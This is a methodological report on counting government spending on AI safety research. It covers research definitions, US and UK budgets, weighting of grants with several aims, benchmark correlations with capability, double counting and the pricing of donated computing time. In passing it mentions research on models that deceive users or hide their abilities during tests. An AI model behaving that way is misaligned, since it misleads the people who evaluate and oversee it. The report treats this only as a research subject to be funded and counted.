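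Law enforcement is the clearest case of government work that isn't research, because the OECD's definition of research excludes routine compliance inspections and the enforcement of standards and regulations. Neither the UK institute nor the US Center is a regulator, so the exclusion matters more for bodies such as the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models under EU law. If an AI Office inspector had to invent a method for reconstructing what a model did during an accident, that work would be research, but the rest of the inspector's salary would count as spending on enforcement.

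### What the US budget documents provide

A congressional statement attached to the appropriations act for fiscal year 2026 sets aside "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" to expand this work through the Center, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service. A clause in the act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives the statement the same effect on how agencies allocate the money as one from a conference committee, the group that settles differences between the House and the Senate.

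The text therefore sets a minimum of $55 million for NIST's spending on AI and a maximum of $10 million for spending through the Center. People often describe the $10 million as the Center's budget, but NIST could spend less than that. Analysts generally understand the $10 million to be part of the $55 million, so a tally should not add the two.

Much of the work under the heading "Research and measurement science" is probably R&D, since measurement science includes devising new ways to measure things, but the heading alone doesn't prove it. NIST (2026) says its priorities for the year include protecting both "critical and emerging technology measurements and standards" and "measurement services". Under OECD rules, each of these could cover research as well as routine work.

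Total funding for NIST's main research account can be a misleading measure of NIST's research. The account, called Scientific and Technical Research and Services, grew by $392 million, or about 46 percent, over fiscal 2025, according to Federal Budget IQ. But funding for NIST's laboratory programs fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million, according to NIST's own slides. The entire increase came from $405.3 million for projects that members of Congress had chosen, many of them outside NIST.

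Counting the agency's whole budget would be worse. Its budget of about $1.85 billion includes $175 million for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary. That program mostly helps small manufacturers improve their businesses.

Larger figures for the Center are proposals. FedScoop (2026), a news site on government technology, reported that Representative Jay Obernolte said in January 2026 that the Center probably needs close to $100 million a year. FedScoop later reported that a draft bill he wrote with Representative Lori Trahan would authorise that amount for each of fiscal years 2027 to 2029. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee approved a bill by Obernolte in June that would put the Center into law. An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money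 later, so a tally that used the $100 million would count ten times the maximum that the 2026 statement allows, and the difference would be money that does not yet exist. The draft bill would also have the Center write voluntary guidelines, so even if Congress provided the full amount, some of it would pay for work outside R&D.

### Grants, staff and administration

An institute that funds outside researchers, as the UK's does, has at least four kinds of cost. Research grants are the easiest to count, provided that the recipients do research and nobody also counts the money as university spending. The cost of in-house research is mostly salaries, so it depends on how much time staff spend on new methods. Testing needs a separate heading, for the reasons above. The fourth cost is administration, for which the OECD's rules produce an odd result.

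Raising and distributing research grants is not R&D, so an agency such as NSF, which mainly funds other people's work, cannot count its grant managers' salaries as research spending. However, the OECD allows a government body that both does research and pays for research elsewhere to include the cost of preparing and monitoring its outside contracts. If a government moved a grant program from a pure funder to an institute with its own laboratory, measured research spending could rise even if researchers received the same money. The difference would usually be small, but someone comparing two countries should know which arrangement each uses.

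Rent, cleaning and security are not research, but the OECD lets an organisation that does research include a share of these costs as overheads. An estimate of research spending will therefore be too low if it includes only the scientists' salaries and too high if it includes all the overheads.

### Should a tally count everything?

Supporters of counting an institute's whole budget argue that AI evaluation is a young safety science. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would deceive its users, and a test that worked last year may be too easy for this year's models or may have leaked into their training data. Running a test therefore also helps researchers find out whether the test is any good. Institutes publish many of their methods, and other researchers build on them. On this view, if a university's paper about a test counts as research, so should the work of a government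 team that discovered the test's faults by using it.

Clinical trials offer a useful precedent. By convention, the OECD treats the three phases of trials before a new drug reaches the market as R&D. A fourth phase, after approval, counts only if it brings a further scientific advance. Testing an AI model before its release looks rather like the first three phases, and monitoring it afterwards looks like the fourth.

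The comparison with clinical trials is weaker than it seems. Clinical trials are a stage in developing a drug, and whether the treatment is safe and works is still an open scientific question. A government institute usually receives a finished or nearly finished model, and its tests are often closer to an outside inspection than to a stage of development. The OECD also adopted its convention so that countries would treat clinical trials the same way. An analyst who creates a similar rule for AI alone makes their own tally harder to compare with others.

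Publication alone doesn't make testing research. A published method helps to show that the work is transferable, but that is only one of the five criteria. The fiftieth report to use the same method gives the public another result, which may be very valuable, but it may not advance the science of testing.

People who would count only the research part worry that spending on oversight will be mistaken for spending on research. If an institute moved half its researchers to routine release checks, counting its whole budget as research would show no change, even though half as many people were doing research. Comparisons between countries would also be less reliable. If one government put its testers in a research institute and another put them in a regulator, the first would appear to spend much more on safety research, although both were paying for the same tests. The OECD lists testing and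 standardisation among the areas where differences in treatment have important effects on international comparisons.

But a research-only count requires staff to record their time or estimate it afterwards, and managers who want a large research figure can describe a routine test as an experiment. The count also leaves out work that may do more for safety than many research papers. A check that finds a dangerous fault a week before a model's release is a good use of public money even if statisticians don't classify it as research.

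The OECD's rule for mixed institutions depends on their main activity. If an organisation mainly does R&D, its testing counts to the extent that it primarily serves the research. If it mainly does something else, analysts should count only the research. Both approaches depend on the purpose of the work and should lead to similar totals when records are good. When records are poor, the starting assumption matters a great deal, because analysts who assume that an institute is a research body will tend to leave its tests in the total.

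A tally of AI safety research should follow the research-only rule, since readers will take "research" to mean work that produces new knowledge. It should list testing and oversight separately, so that a government that spends more on them than on research doesn't appear to neglect safety.

### One institute, several totals

The Center's $10 million illustrates how much this choice matters. In a hypothetical split, the Center spends the full amount in one year: $3 million on new tests and experimental environments, $4 million on established tests, $2 million on guidelines and standards, and $1 million on management.

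The total is $10 million if all of the Center's spending counts, and $3 million if only the research does, or about $3.3 million with a proportional share of management costs. If the established tests mainly serve the research, they count too, and the total rises to about $7.8 million. If the Center spends only $6 million in the same proportions, the research and its share of management costs come to $2 million.

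| Rule | Total |
|---|---|
| All of NIST's AI research and measurement science | At least $55 million |
| Everything at the Center, at the maximum | $10 million |
| New methods and established tests, with overheads | About $7.8 million |
| New methods only, with overheads | About $3.3 million |
| New methods only, if the Center spends $6 million | $2 million |

The first two rows come from the appropriations statement and the other three from the assumed split. Counting everything gives a total $6.7 million higher than counting only new methods, and about two thirds of that difference is the cost of established tests, including their share of management. For the Center, then, it would be most useful to find out whether it runs those tests to check particular models or to answer a question about models in general.

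## How should grants and institutes with several aims be divided?

To count an award with several aims, an analyst has to choose a weight, the fraction of its value to treat as safety research. The usual rules give such different results that the same 30 million in awards can be counted as 1 million or 30 million of safety research. The most accurate weight is generally the share of staff time or direct costs that goes to safety, but outsiders can seldom see records of either, so they often have to use a cruder estimate.

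### The rules and their formulas

Under every rule, the tally T is the sum of the awards' values, A, each multiplied by its weight, w:

T = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + …

| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| Primary purpose | 1 if safety is the main aim, otherwise 0 |
| Full count | 1 if any aim is safety, otherwise 0 |
| Share of aims | Number of safety aims ÷ number of aims |
| Share of staff | Staff time on safety ÷ all staff time |
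| Fixed coefficients | 1 if safety is a principal aim, 0.4 if it is a lesser aim, otherwise 0 |
| Net effect | Safety share − k × capability share |

In the net-effect rule, k is the harm a unit of capability research does relative to the good a unit of safety research does. This rule is the only one that can give an award a negative weight.

Suppose a government makes four awards. A project worth 1 million is purely about alignment. A grant of 5 million has four aims, and safety is one of them. An institute gets 20 million for five research themes, including one on safety. The remaining grant, of 4 million, has two aims, and safety is the less important one. In millions, the rules give:

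| Award | Primary purpose | Share of aims | Coefficients of 100 and 40% | Full count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment project | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grant with one aim in four | 0 | 1.25 | 2 | 5 |
| Institute with one theme in five | 0 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Grant with one aim in two | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Total | 1 | 8.25 | 12.6 | 30 |

The primary-purpose rule is easy to apply, and it puts each award under one subject, so the totals for all subjects add up to what the government spent. But the results depend on how a funder divides its money into awards. If the government had funded the institute's five themes as five separate awards of 4 million, the tally would have risen from 1 million to 5 million with no change in the research.

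A full count shows how much money went to awards with some safety content, so it is a reasonable upper limit on safety research spending but a poor estimate of it. If analysts of four different subjects each counted the 5 million grant in full, it would appear to have paid for 20 million of research. An analyst can calculate both this upper limit and the primary-purpose total from the primary and secondary labels that the Federation of American Scientists gave NSF awards.

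Dividing an award equally among its aims avoids both problems, but it assumes that every aim costs the same. The number of aims also depends on how the applicants wrote the proposal. If the applicants for the 4 million grant had split their other aim in two, safety would be one of three aims, and its share would fall from 2 million to about 1.3 million.

Staff time is a better basis because it reflects what people work on. If 12 of the institute's 100 full-time researchers work on safety, its safety share is 2.4 million instead of 4 million, and the tally falls to 6.65 million. Staff time can still understate safety spending if the safety team uses far more computing time than its colleagues, and direct costs are then the better measure.

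### How aid agencies mark projects with several aims

Aid agencies have worked on the same problem for more than 25 years. A single irrigation project can help farmers, save water and prepare a region for drought, and donors want to know how much of their aid addresses climate change. They use the Rio markers, named after the three Rio conventions on climate change, biodiversity and desertification. The current rules are in the OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), a handbook for officials who report aid.

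Officials give a project a score for each environmental aim:

- **2, principal:** The aim was fundamental to the project, which the donor would not have funded without it.
- **1, significant:** The project has other main aims, but the donor shaped or adjusted it to serve this one as well.
- **0, not targeted:** Somebody examined the project and found that it did not target the aim in any significant way.
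- **Blank:** Nobody has assessed the project.

A tally of AI safety research should enter zero for awards that a reader has rejected and leave unread awards blank, so that the two can be told apart.

Officials score a project by its stated purpose, not its results. As with any test of stated motive, the wording can decide the score. A project to help clinics cope with diseases that climate change is making more common can get the climate adaptation marker, but not if its documents describe treating those diseases without mentioning climate change.

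To guard against this, the handbook tells officials that a project will probably score zero if it only obeys environmental law, only limits the damage it would itself cause, or adds something minor, such as rooftop plants during a school refit that is already under way. By the same reasoning, a grant to develop medical software would score zero for safety if the applicants promised only to follow data protection law and check for errors before release. Specific safety activities, or indicators that the researchers must report on, would support a score of 1.

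A project can have more than one principal aim. If the two aims of the 4 million grant in the invented portfolio had been equally important, and the funder would have refused the grant without the safety aim, safety would be a principal aim and the grant would count in full. The portfolio's total would then be 15 million instead of 12.6 million. One judgement about what a funder would otherwise have done can therefore change the total by 2.4 million.

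The OECD calls the markers descriptive rather than strictly quantitative, since they apply to a project's full value. Its sector codes, by contrast, divide that value among the economic sectors a project supports. Officials can give a project up to ten codes, each with a percentage, and the percentages must sum to 100. This is a version of the share rule, and it works because the donor assigns the percentages when it reports the project.

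### Turning the scores into money

The scores themselves don't contain a 40 percent coefficient. Donors add coefficients afterwards, when they report climate finance to the United Nations, and they choose different ones. For the OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied* (2024), 30 donors described their methods, and 20 of them mainly used fixed coefficients. Applied to the invented portfolio, with only the alignment project as principal, their coefficients give these totals:

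| Donors | Principal | Significant | Portfolio total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 100% | 30% | 9.7 million |
| EU, Ireland, Norway | 100% | 40% | 12.6 million |
| Austria, Denmark, Japan | 100% | 50% | 15.5 million |
| Switzerland | 85% | 50% | 15.35 million |
| Czechia, Iceland, Poland, Slovenia | 100% | 100% | 30 million |

Poland's total is three times Canada's, although both would have read the same four awards and scored them identically. The lesser aims account for 29 million of the 30 million difference.

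Donors that estimate each project separately tend to get figures below 40 percent. The Agence Française de Développement, which runs most of France's climate-related aid, most often assigned 22 or 23 percent to projects with climate as a significant aim. Finland's most common figures were 20 percent for adaptation and 10 percent for cutting emissions. The Netherlands looked closely at a few large programs and gave them between 1 and 27 percent. These figures are for climate projects, and the Netherlands may have picked programs for which 40 percent was obviously too high. Even so, they suggest that 40 percent is generous for an award in which safety is a minor theme.

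Unlike most donors, the French agency also estimates the climate share first and then derives the score from it. A share from 5 percent to just under 50 percent is scored "significant", and a share of 50 percent or more is scored "principal". Staff using this method on the invented portfolio could record the shares of aims and report 8.25 million. An outsider who saw only the scores, and counted principal grants at the usual 100 percent and significant ones at 40 percent, would get 15 million, because the 4 million grant would count as principal. An agency that has estimated shares should therefore publish them with the scores.

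### The EU's 0, 40 and 100 percent

The EU adapted the Rio markers for its whole budget. The European Commission's *Climate Mainstreaming Architecture in the 2021-2027 Multiannual Financial Framework* (2022) sets out three coefficients. Spending counts at 100 percent if the Commission expects a substantial contribution to climate goals, 40 percent if a positive contribution that is more than marginal, and 0 percent if a neutral effect. For national recovery plans, the Commission's *Methodology for climate tracking under the Facility* combines the coefficient with the estimated cost of each measure. Together, the results must be at least 37 percent of the plan's total.

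The European Commission uses this arithmetic to project that the EU will contribute €662 billion to climate objectives between 2021 and 2027, or 34 percent of the budget. Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2026), reports that the Commission has proposed the same three coefficients for 2028 to 2034. The agency expects them to influence where money goes much more in those years, because the Commission plans to drop the rules that reserved funds for climate and biodiversity.

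In its current budget, the EU mostly classifies spending by its expected effect rather than its stated intention. Previously, officials could classify a building renovation differently depending on whether its purpose was to save energy or to create living space, even if it saved the same amount of energy. Now the same type of spending gets the same coefficient in every program. The European Commission makes an exception for activities with only an indirect effect, such as research and training. Intention is still a key part of the test for these, because they have no clear effect on emissions. Almost every AI safety award is for research, so anyone using the EU's method to tally them would mostly be applying this exception.

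The coefficients have also inflated totals. The Commission reported that the EU had spent €216 billion, or 20.1 percent of its 2014–2020 budget, on climate action. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) estimates that this figure was overstated by at least €72 billion, which leaves about 13 percent. The auditors used the Commission's three coefficients and call their estimates indicative.

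Over 80 percent of the overstatement came from farm spending. The Commission counted 8 percent of one large part of the payments to farmers as climate spending, because it treated 20 percent of the money as making a moderate contribution and multiplied that share by 40 percent. This added €17.5 billion to the climate total. The auditors would have counted none of it, because they considered an 8 percent contribution insignificant. The error was smaller in research, where the auditors found unreasonable coefficients for nine of the 24 projects they examined, which overstated the research program's climate spending by about 1 percent.

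The institute in the invented portfolio has the same influence as those farm payments. The 8 million it contributes to the 12.6 million is twice the cost of its safety theme. The analyst could avoid this by applying the coefficients to each of the five themes, which would give 4 million for the safety theme and nothing for the others. Analysts with limited time should therefore look for the largest institute's internal budget before they reread the small grants.

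A change in coefficients can also look like a change in spending. When the Commission applied the next period's coefficients to transport and energy projects from 2014–2020, their climate contribution rose from €11 billion to €21 billion. Anyone who publishes an annual AI safety figure should recalculate earlier years whenever the coefficients change.

### Awards that also advance capability

Some safety grants also make AI systems more capable. For instance, a grant to train a model to check its own reasoning might reduce dangerous mistakes and raise the model's math scores. Analysts disagree about whether to count such a grant in full, count only part of it, or subtract the capability effect.

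It can be argued that a grant with both safety and capability aims should count in full, because a tally of research spending measures what a government pays for, not the results. Health statisticians don't deduct money from cancer research because a drug has side effects. The classifier needs to know only that the safety aim is real, which the application and the planned tests may well show. However, the tally would then include the cost of all the capability work even when the safety aim is minor.

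Discounting deals with that by counting only the safety part of the work. The classifier has to know how the researchers divide their time or money, which is difficult when one experiment serves both aims. When researchers train a model to check its reasoning, the same hours serve both safety and mathematics, so any split would be a convention.

Supporters of subtraction argue that safety research has to keep up with capability, and that an award that advances both may leave people no safer. They can point to the European Court of Auditors, which criticised the European Commission for counting helpful effects on the climate and ignoring harmful ones. France scores spending in its national budget from −1 (unfavourable) to 3 (most favourable). The auditors reported that 6.6 percent of the French budget was favourable, 1.7 percent was unfavourable, 0.9 percent was mixed, and the rest had no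 impact.

Subtraction requires far more knowledge than the other approaches. Besides predicting the benefit of the safety work, the classifier must estimate how much the capability work raises the risk of serious harm, and compare the two. Suppose capability is one of the four aims of the 5 million grant, two of the institute's five themes, and the other aim of the 4 million grant. The capability work then costs 11.25 million and the safety work 8.25 million. If capability research does as much harm per unit of money as safety research does good, the tally is −3 million. If it does a quarter as much harm, the tally is about 5.4 million. Nobody knows the right ratio, and in this example it determines whether the total is positive or negative.

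Subtracting capability work also gives a perverse result unless the analyst does it for every government AI award. A pure capability grant left out of the tally counts as zero. If its researchers add a small safety aim, the grant enters the tally as a negative amount, so the added safety work lowers the government's safety total. It is better to record capability work in a separate column, as the French figures do with unfavourable spending, and to leave it out of the sum.

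### What *Safetywashing* measured

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how often safety measures and capability overlap. It examines whether common safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) measure anything separate from capability. The title refers to passing off capability improvements as safety progress.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of language, knowledge and reasoning. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the single combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation and gave each model a capability score. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model. A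 correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means they are reversed.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows fewer stereotypes | 28.5% |
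| GCG | Resists automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Knows less that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability and the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore raise its score on many safety tests by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues named grant applications as one source of the problem, since researchers may describe capability work as safety work to appeal to funders.

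The choice of measure mattered even within one subject. Calibration research tries to make a model's confidence match how often it is right. Of two common measures of calibration, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with the models' accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. Two grants on calibration could therefore have similar abstracts, but a team using the Brier score could report success merely by switching to a more accurate model.

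These results can't be used as weights when tallying safety funding. A correlation of 78.7 percent does not mean that 21.3 percent of a grant went to safety. The results compare models that differ in size and training, whereas a research team often tries to improve a single model. If the team makes that model more truthful without making it larger, it may have achieved something that scaling would not have. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can be useful for comparing methods on a single model, but they argue that researchers tend to stop limiting comparisons in this way once a benchmark becomes popular.

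The researchers also conclude that alignment theory has been a counterproductive guide to safety research, but their data don't establish this. A high correlation could mean that alignment research is capability research under another name, or that the benchmarks test only ordinary helpfulness and miss the rare, dangerous cases that worry alignment researchers. The study left out interpretability and the detection of hidden faults planted in models because neither had well-established benchmarks, so it is little help with many of the awards in a narrow tally.

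The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may have changed. Ren and colleagues suspected that two older robustness tests had once measured something distinct but had become hard to separate from general performance. An analyst reading an application can still use the method, by asking whether a larger model with no safety work would do better on the measure the researchers plan to report. If it would, the analyst should look more closely before counting the whole award as safety research.

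### Three public examples

ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. The plan was to build AI that helps people describe a real system, such as an electricity grid, mathematically and then uses proofs to check that another AI's actions will stay within agreed limits. The program had separate parts for mathematical tools, machine learning and practical applications.

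The primary-purpose rule counts the whole £59 million, as does a coefficient of 100 percent, since ARIA would hardly have funded the program without its safety aim. The share rule could count less, because the applications were also meant to show that the approach has economic value, and an AI that is better at writing proofs is more capable. An analyst who wanted to subtract the gain in capability would have to guess how much it adds to companies' existing work on mathematical reasoning.

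DARPA's Assured Autonomy program funded ways to check that vehicles and other machines with learning components behave safely, both before and during use. Safety assurance was its main subject, so the program counts in full under the broad definition. But better assurance also lets armed forces use autonomous machines in more situations. Anyone applying a net-effect rule would have to weigh the accidents prevented against the consequences of that wider use, and people will disagree about those consequences for political as well as technical reasons.

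Canada's national AI institutes resemble the 20 million institute in the invented portfolio. The federal government supports Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto through CIFAR, a research organisation. Mila's researchers work on safety, health, climate and general machine learning. The primary-purpose rule would count none of Mila's budget as safety research, and a full count would include all of it. Neither estimate is sensible, so an analyst should ask for staff numbers or use the share of researchers whose recent work meets the definition.

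### How the same money gets counted twice

Canada's funding also passes through several organizations. The federal government reports what it gives CIFAR, CIFAR reports what it gives the institutes, and the institutes report what they spend. If a ministry gives a council 10 million, the council passes 8 million of it to an institute, and the institute spends 2 million of that on safety, the three records add up to 20 million, even though only 2 million was spent on safety research.

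In aid reporting, donors do not put Rio markers on their general contributions to international organisations, because those organisations mark their own projects. To credit the donors, the OECD's *Imputed multilateral climate shares methodology* (2023) calculates the share of an organisation's spending that went to climate, usually over two years, and applies that share to the contributions. If 3 percent of the money a research council recently awarded went to AI safety, this method would attribute 3 million of a 100 million contribution to safety. The OECD calls the result an approximation, because an organisation may not spend money in the year it receives it. Analysts can use the method to show which government body paid, but also adding the council's own awards would count the same money twice.

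For a safety tally, it is usually best to count money at the last public award that describes the research, and to record where the money came from. That award has the most specific description, so the weight will be more accurate. The tally will leave out money that the council has not yet awarded, but that money has not yet paid for any research.

Joint funding causes errors when each partner reports the whole amount. NSF and NIST share the $20 million award to TRAILS, so adding the full figure from both agencies would give $40 million. Private money, such as that in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, can also inflate a public total. The European Court of Auditors found that the European Commission had included national money in the climate figure for the EU's social fund, which overstated EU spending by €1.5 billion, or 38 percent.

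Studentships, which pay a doctoral student's fees and living costs, are easy to count twice because they can appear both within a larger award and separately. Suppose a council gives a university 10 million for a doctoral centre with 50 students, five of whom study AI safety. Dividing the award equally among the students gives 1 million for safety. If the council also publishes a record for each student, adding those five records would count the same 1 million again. If a supervisor's research grant also pays part of a student's costs, the analyst should count only that part under the grant.

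A tally that draws on both grants and university accounts can count overheads twice. If a grant of 1 million includes 300,000 for overheads, and the university lists that 300,000 as its own support for research, the tally reaches 1.3 million. Analysts should also treat overheads the same way for grants and institutes. If the 20 million institute spends 15 million directly on five equal themes and 5 million on shared services, its safety theme costs 3 million without overheads and 4 million with them.

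Subject labels can lead to double counting even when every record is correct. The European Commission allows one euro to count towards both climate and biodiversity if it serves both, but warns against adding the two totals. The OECD adds the projects marked for each aim and subtracts those marked for both. If a government labels 10 million of awards "robustness" and 6 million "interpretability", and 3 million of awards have both labels, it has spent 13 million on the two subjects together.

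## How should computing time, model access and data be counted?

A tally should list computing time, model access and data alongside the cash total, in units such as processor-hours, and state the price used whenever it converts them into money. Counting only cash leaves out this in-kind support. But adding it can make the total several times larger, and some of the added amount may be company money, or public money that the tally already includes.

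A university team studying whether a language model hides its abilities during tests might receive a $400,000 cash grant and 500,000 free processor-hours from a public supercomputing centre. A processor-hour is one chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) in AI work, running for one hour. If only cash is counted, the team's support is $400,000. If a cloud company would charge $3 an hour for the same chips, the processor-hours are worth another $1.5 million, which brings the total to $1.9 million.

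### Who supplies the computing time

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of supercomputers that researchers, small companies and public bodies can use for free. UKRI funds it on the government's behalf, according to a ministerial answer copied in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. AIRR's £300 million first phase paid for Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol, which has 5,444 GPUs, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). UKRI and the science department shared the cost of Zenith, a newer machine at Cambridge, according to the UK government's *Expression of Interest* (2026). In the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), ministers committed over £1 billion to expanding AIRR's capacity twentyfold by 2030.

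One of the two ways safety researchers can get time on AIRR is through the AI Security Institute's dedicated track. The roadmap guarantees this track but does not state how many hours it includes, and the institute decides how to divide them. The institute is to use the time for work such as evaluating models and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), so some of it would count as testing rather than research.

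Other researchers apply through open calls. UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of the roughly 47.7 million hours its GPUs would supply if they all ran all year. Each project could receive between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, but no cash. AI safety was not among the call's six priority areas, which included fusion energy and medical research, but a safety team might have qualified under "AI for scientific discovery", which covers new algorithms. Neither the roadmap nor the call gives the share of AIRR that goes to safety projects, so an analyst should leave that entry blank instead of assuming zero.

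The Alignment Project is easier to classify because all its grants are for research on alignment and control. Even a narrow tally can include the whole program, but only part of the money comes from governments. The AI Security Institute leads a coalition that includes UKRI, ARIA and public bodies from Canada and Australia, as well as OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and several philanthropic and private funds.

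At the launch in July 2025, ministers announced over £15 million of backing and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from AWS. It is unclear from the UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, whether the £15 million includes the credits. In February 2026, new partners added £12 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. This brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

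The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* gives the latest figures, with over £27 million awarded to over 60 projects. Applications are closed, and the institute thinks a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, although the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* had promised a second round that summer. Forecasts for 2026 should therefore exclude that round.

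None of these announcements gives the public share of the £27 million. Subtracting OpenAI's £5.6 million leaves about £21.4 million. If the total also includes £5 million of AWS credits, about £16.4 million remains, and contributions from the other companies and the private funds would reduce that further. Recording the full £27 million as public spending would therefore overstate public spending by at least £5.6 million.

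The AI Security Institute puts together a grant package for each project, which may include cash, computing credits and help from its own researchers. Two grants with the same announced value could therefore include very different amounts of cash. The researchers' time benefits the project, but their salaries are already in the institute's budget.

International comparisons can count some Alignment Project grants twice. Amii (2026) reported that two of its researchers had won funding from the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program, as part of the Alignment Project. A Canadian tally should include those two grants. If a British tally includes the project's full £27 million, adding the two tallies may count the Canadian money twice.

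In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers access to computing time, data and models contributed by federal agencies and companies. Official budget figures are too broad to show what it spends on safety. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) includes a request of about $1.43 billion for computing infrastructure, with no separate line for NAIRR or for safety projects. An analyst would have to review each NAIRR project and record how many computing hours it received and who contributed them, because a company's contribution is not public spending.

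### Four prices for the same hours

An analyst who wants to put a money value on the 500,000 hours can price them in four ways.

Counting free computing time at its market price, meaning what the team would have paid a commercial provider, makes it comparable with a cash grant that researchers spend on cloud services. AIRR has used something close to this in a pilot for small and medium-sized companies. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered about 20 projects up to £400,000 of cloud credits each, so the pilot could provide at most about £8 million.

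Market prices tend to overstate the value of the support. Large customers often negotiate discounts, and a team that had to pay might have run a smaller experiment. Recipients also have reasons to prefer a high value. Cosine, a London startup, describes its AIRR allocation as worth millions of pounds, according to DataCentreNews UK, but the company is promoting its products and is not a neutral source for that estimate.

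The full cost is what the public pays to provide an hour, including a share of the purchase price. Accountants spread that price over the machine's useful life, which they call depreciation:

Full cost per hour = (purchase price ÷ years of use + yearly running cost) ÷ hours supplied per year

Suppose the supercomputer cost $80 million, will last five years, costs $9.6 million a year to run and supplies 16 million processor-hours a year. Depreciation is $16 million a year, so the yearly cost is $25.6 million, or $1.60 per processor-hour.

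The full cost depends on how long the machine lasts and how busy it is. If the centre replaces it after four years, the full cost rises to $1.85 an hour. If the machine supplies only half as many hours and costs the same to run, the full cost is $3.20 an hour, which is more than the market price. An inefficient centre would then appear to give safety researchers more support than an efficient one for the same number of hours.

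The running cost covers electricity, cooling, maintenance and staff. In this example, it is $9.6 million divided by 16 million hours, or $0.60 an hour. This price suits a total that already includes the purchase of the machine. If the total leaves out the purchase, a government that owns its supercomputers looks less generous than one that rents cloud time, because only the cloud price includes the cost of the hardware.

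The value of the displaced use is what the hours would have been worth to whoever would otherwise have used them. That value is zero if the chips would have been idle, but it could be higher than the market price if other users were waiting. For example, if half the 500,000 hours would have gone unused and a company would have paid $2 an hour for the rest, the displaced use is worth $0.5 million.

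| Method | Price per hour | Value of 500,000 hours | With the $400,000 grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | $3.00 | $1.5 million | $1.9 million |
| Full cost | $1.60 | $0.8 million | $1.2 million |
| Displaced use | $1.00 on average | $0.5 million | $0.9 million |
| Running cost | $0.60 | $0.3 million | $0.7 million |

Economists might prefer the displaced use because it measures what society gives up, but it is the hardest of the four to estimate. AIRR does have a queue. *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), by Sovereign AI, the government's fund for British AI companies, reports over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU-hours in total. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that many. Because people ask for more of something when it is free, the requests show that the hours are scarce but not what anyone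 would pay for them.

UKRI needs to put a price on computing time to apply its own subsidy rules. Under the 2026 open access call, computing time can make up at most 70 percent of the eligible costs of an industrial research project at a small company. A company with £300,000 of other costs could therefore receive computing time worth up to £700,000. Checking this limit requires a price per hour, but neither the call nor the earlier guidance from UKRI (2025) gives one. Universities do not have to state their project costs, so an analyst may find only the number of hours for an academic safety project.

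For a tally of public spending, full cost is usually the best of the four because it is closest to what taxpayers paid. Market price is better for comparing researchers in different countries, because some get free computing hours and others get cash to buy them. Using one price for some awards and another for the rest would make the total meaningless.

### When infrastructure is booked twice

Governments usually announce a supercomputer as an infrastructure investment, long before anyone knows who will use it. In the invented case, the government records $80 million for AI infrastructure in the first year. Two years later, the centre gives 500,000 hours to the safety team, and an analyst adds $0.8 million to the safety tally. Each figure is reasonable by itself, but anyone who adds infrastructure and safety together to get total public spending on AI will count part of the machine twice.

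Of the $0.8 million, $0.5 million is depreciation, which counts part of the purchase price a second time. The other $0.3 million is running cost, which is counted twice only if the infrastructure figure includes the cost of operating the machine.

One solution is to move the safety team's share of the machine's cost from infrastructure to safety. Over five years, the machine costs $128 million to buy and run and supplies 80 million hours. The safety team uses 0.625 percent of those hours, which cost $0.8 million. The analyst can record $0.8 million under safety and $127.2 million under infrastructure, so the total stays at $128 million.

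That works for a total covering the machine's whole life, but a yearly total is harder because the government paid for the machine long before the team used it. The OECD's Frascati Manual counts the full cost of equipment when an organisation buys it and excludes depreciation. An analyst who follows this rule should not add the full cost of the hours to a total that already includes the purchase, but can still list the hours in a note without a money value.

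Counting a whole supercomputer as safety spending because safety researchers use it is a much larger mistake. The AI Security Institute and the startups that Sovereign AI supports both have guaranteed access to AIRR, and other researchers use it for materials science and medicine. Counting AIRR's first phase this way would add £300 million to a British tally, more than ten times the Alignment Project's combined public and private funding.

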